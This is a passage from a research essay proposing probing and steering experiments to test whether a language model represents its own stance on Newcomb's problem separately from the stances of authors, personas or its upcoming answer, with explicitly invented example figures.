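Similar methods have worked for other preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* estimated how much a model values tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from its activations. The estimates were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the original run and later ones. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used a model's own behaviour to find a direction for its attitude to risk. This direction controlled the model's behaviour better than two baseline methods.

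Like a truth probe, an endorsement probe might detect expert opinion instead of the model's own stance. To prevent this, the researcher should choose claims so that minority views are equally common among those the model accepts and those it rejects. The probe may also fail to transfer between subjects. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found a direction in Mistral-7B that shifted answers about moral dilemmas between duties and consequences, but the direction had no such effect on political questions. The same method found no working direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT. An endorsement probe should therefore succeed on a whole subject left out of its training before anyone trusts it on decision theory.

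The second solution is to fine-tune copies of one model to choose differently. The researcher would train half the copies on examples of one-boxing and half on examples of two-boxing, without mentioning theories or authors. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that training on choices can shift a stance. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, favoured causal decision theory more after it played games against its twin in reinforcement learning (training that rewards some of a model's outputs). The training may also have lowered the model's opinion of LessWrong, an online forum whose users typically endorse one-boxing. The fine-tuned copies could therefore differ in their opinions of certain authors as well as in their own stance, so the researcher would have to measure both.

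Fine-tuning also leaves other traces, so a probe might be picking out individual copies. To prevent this, the researcher would fit the probe on some copies and test it on others, which should be fine-tuned with different examples and random starting conditions. With only two test copies of each kind, random guesses, one per copy, would all be right one time in 16. With five of each kind, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

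The same direction may not work in every copy of the model. Sturgeon and colleagues found that making Llama 3.3 70B misaligned rotated its truth direction, so that its cosine similarity with the original direction was about 0.58. Fitting a separate probe to each copy would avoid this but bring back the one-class problem, so a single probe has to be trained on several copies at once.

### Four hypotheses about what the probe reads

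Suppose a probe separates one-boxing from two-boxing on ordinary prompts. The probe might be detecting the topic under discussion, the current speaker's stance, the model's own stance or the answer the model is about to give. To find out which, the researcher can start with a prompt in which everything favours one-boxing: Calder defends it, the persona prefers it, the prompt requires it as the answer, and the copy of the model learned to choose it. The table shows what the probe should indicate just before the reply when only one of these changes to two-boxing.

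| What the probe reads | Author changes | Persona changes | Required answer changes | Model copy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic under discussion | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Current speaker's stance | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Model's own stance | One box | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Coming answer | One box | One box | Two boxes | One box |

Without the last column, a probe for the model's own stance would look the same as a probe that always indicates one box.

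The first column needs a further test, because a probe for the author's stance would also change when Calder's view does. In an extra version, Calder describes the case for two-boxing at length and then rejects it. A probe for the topic should indicate two-boxing, while a probe for the author's stance should indicate one-boxing.

Applying the probe at different points in the conversation tests the speaker hypothesis, that the probe tracks the view of whoever is speaking. If the hypothesis is right, the probe's output should match the user's view while the model reads the user's message, and the persona's view by the start of the reply.

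A probe may still be detecting the answer the model is about to give, even if readings are taken before the model starts to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), linear probes on two small reasoning models could predict, before any visible reasoning, whether the model would decide to use a tool. The researcher should therefore include prompts that end with an unrelated question, such as what colour the boxes are. On these prompts, a probe that detects only the upcoming answer should do no better than chance.

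### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two probes from different layers both reach 95% accuracy on prompts where all the stances agree. The researcher then tests them on all 32 versions of each of 40 problems and measures how often each probe matches each label. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Label | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Author's stance | 52% | 51% |
| User's stance | 51% | 54% |
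| Persona's stance | 91% | 58% |
| Required answer | 55% | 53% |
| Model copy's stance | 53% | 86% |

Probe A mostly reads the speaker's stance, and probe B mostly reads the model's own. The ordinary prompts didn't reveal this difference because both probes scored equally on them.

A probe can't score highly on two labels at once in this design. Any two labels agree on half the prompts and disagree on the other half. Where they agree, the probe can match both, but where they disagree, it matches exactly one. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most

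½ × 200% + ½ × 100% = 150%.

Probe A matches the persona's stance 91% of the time, so it can't match any other label more than 59% of the time.

Whether probe B's 58% for the persona is distinguishable from chance depends on how many of the results are independent. If all 1,280 prompts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and 58% would be far above chance. But versions of the same problem share most of their text. If the probe got either all the versions of each problem right or all of them wrong, there would be only 40 independent results, and the standard error would be about 8 points. The researcher should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems.

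### Steering the two directions

The researcher would steer the model along two directions to test whether it uses its own stance when it chooses. The "own" direction comes from the endorsement probe or the fine-tuned copies, and the "author" direction from a probe fitted to Calder's stance.

Steering along the own direction should change the model's choices in problems it has not seen, but not its report of what David Lewis argued. Steering along the author direction should do the reverse. Psychologists who study brain injuries call such a pattern a *double dissociation*. One half of it would be weaker evidence, because one task may simply be easier to disrupt than the other. These invented results show the predicted pattern, in percentage points of change:

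| Direction | Choices in new problems | Reports of what Lewis argued |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 30 | 3 |
| Author | 4 | 25 |
| Random | 1 | 1 |

Differences in the model's initial confidence alone could produce half of this pattern. Suppose that steering lowers the log odds of an answer by 1 in both tasks. If the model initially gives a choice a probability of 50%, steering lowers it to 27%. If it initially gives a probability of 97% to the answer that Lewis took both boxes, steering lowers it only to 92%. The same change in log odds then looks four or five times as large for choices as for reports.

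*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered a similar limit when it steered models in strategic games. The unsteered models' preference for the expected action ranged from 0.41 to 0.97, so in some games it had little room to increase. The researcher should compare changes in log odds and include little-known and invented authors about whom the model is less certain.

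The two tasks should also have different answers. If both are answered with "one box" or "two boxes", steering might only make one phrase more likely. The model could choose whether to cooperate or defect in the choice task, and name the author who defended a given view in the report task.

The question set that Kundu and colleagues used contains suitable new problems. In one, two exact copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second doesn't see the first one's move. Another is about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The set labels the Alice question a test of capability, so steering along the direction for the model's own stance should not change the answer. Each item needs checking. In one, a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking, and the question is whether waking late causes heart attacks.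 The set labels this a question of attitude, but evidential and causal theorists would presumably both answer "no".

Steering may have only small effects. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* found that steering along a direction for the players' incentives shifted choices only weakly, and only in some games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models' representations of hidden facts about their opponents, such as the opponents' strategies or cards, and found that this only weakly influenced the models' actions.

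### Controls

To check that the results don't depend on wording, the researcher should find each direction with one set of phrasings and test it with another. Vectors that steer about equally well can point in different directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built with different prompts. Two directions should therefore count as the same only if they have the same effects.

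The experiment needs to balance the answer letters and report the results for each letter separately. Tan and colleagues split the positive answers equally between "A" and "B" and still found that steering worked better for one letter, and which letter it was differed between behaviours.

The model may associate Lewis's name with two-boxing even when the prompt doesn't state his view, so most authors in the prompts should have invented names and randomly assigned views. A few prompts could also describe a fictional Lewis who defended one-boxing, to separate what the text states from what the model learned in training.

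As a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, the researcher can give each invented author a fixed, meaningless label, such as "red" or "blue", and compare how well a probe learns the labels with how well it learns the authors' stances. The same check on the fine-tuned copies would show how easily a probe can recognise a copy it has already seen.

Steering along a meaningful but irrelevant direction is a stricter comparison than steering along a random one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, steering the models along a direction for true versus false statements, about as strong as the direction for using a tool, changed none of their decisions.

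### Interpreting a negative result

If no probe finds the model's own stance, the model may not have one. It might instead represent its stance in a way that a weighted sum of the activations can't detect, or at layers and positions that nobody examined. It may also form a view only when asked, in which case activations recorded during an unrelated task, such as counting commas, wouldn't contain it.

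Failed steering is just as ambiguous unless some other direction is known to steer the same model. When Okcu and colleagues tried to steer gpt-oss-20b through a maze, the chosen direction and a random one each produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases. The representation they targeted did predict how settled the model was on a move. But they knew of no direction that reliably steers this model, so the failure could mean that the model doesn't use the representation or that the method was too weak.

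The researcher could check the chosen layer and position by patching the whole activation there from a fine-tuned one-boxing copy into a fine-tuned two-boxing copy. If the choice doesn't change, the layer or position is probably wrong. If the choice does change but steering along the own direction has no effect, the copies' activations differ there in a way that affects the choice, and the own direction doesn't capture that difference.

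A researcher can also predict some steering failures. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions. If these differences point in many directions for one-boxing, a single direction probably can't represent the behaviour well, and a null result would be weak evidence about whether the model has a stance.

A negative result would be most informative if only the direction for the model's own stance failed. Suppose it fails in several models, while probes and steering work for the author's and the persona's stances and patching between copies changes choices. This would be good evidence against a separate linear representation of the model's own stance at the places tested. The model could still have a stance in the behavioural sense, because it might choose consistently.

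The double dissociation could also fail for a model that has separate representations. If a model one-boxes because it defers to a particular author, changing its representation of what the author argued should change its choice too. The researcher could test for this by telling the model that the author later retracted the argument and checking whether its choice changes.

### The model's stance or the assistant's?

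Even if the experiment succeeds completely, the "own" direction may only mark the stance of the default assistant persona. Both ways of getting examples are open to this objection, because the endorsement probe learns from answers that the assistant gives, and fine-tuning a chat model on choices may change only how the assistant behaves.

Having the model play the engineer, who takes both boxes, answers part of the objection. If the "own" direction still indicates one box, it isn't tracking the current speaker. But the model could represent the absent assistant's view in the same way as it represents Calder's. The direction would then encode one more attributed stance, and calling it "own" would be misleading.

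Existing results partly support this objection. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that tracks which tasks the model prefers. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different personas. The model seems to use much of the same representation for whichever character is speaking, as the speaker hypothesis predicts. The assistant role is also not a neutral baseline. When Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between "liberal" and "good" rose from almost zero to 0.21.

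A researcher could also steer along the own direction while the model plays the engineer, and ask what the assistant, the engineer, and a stranger with no stated view would each choose. If only the answer about the assistant changes, the direction probably encodes a view that the model attributes to the assistant character. If the answer about the stranger also changes, the direction works more like a default that the model applies when the text doesn't state a view.

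But even such a default could come from the assistant. In Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test, training the assistant also changed what the model predicted in the user's message. Repeating the experiment on the base model, before any assistant training, would help to settle this. If the same direction already affects the base model's choices, assistant training did not create it. The direction could still encode the view of a typical author, though, because a base model writes as whatever author its text suggests.
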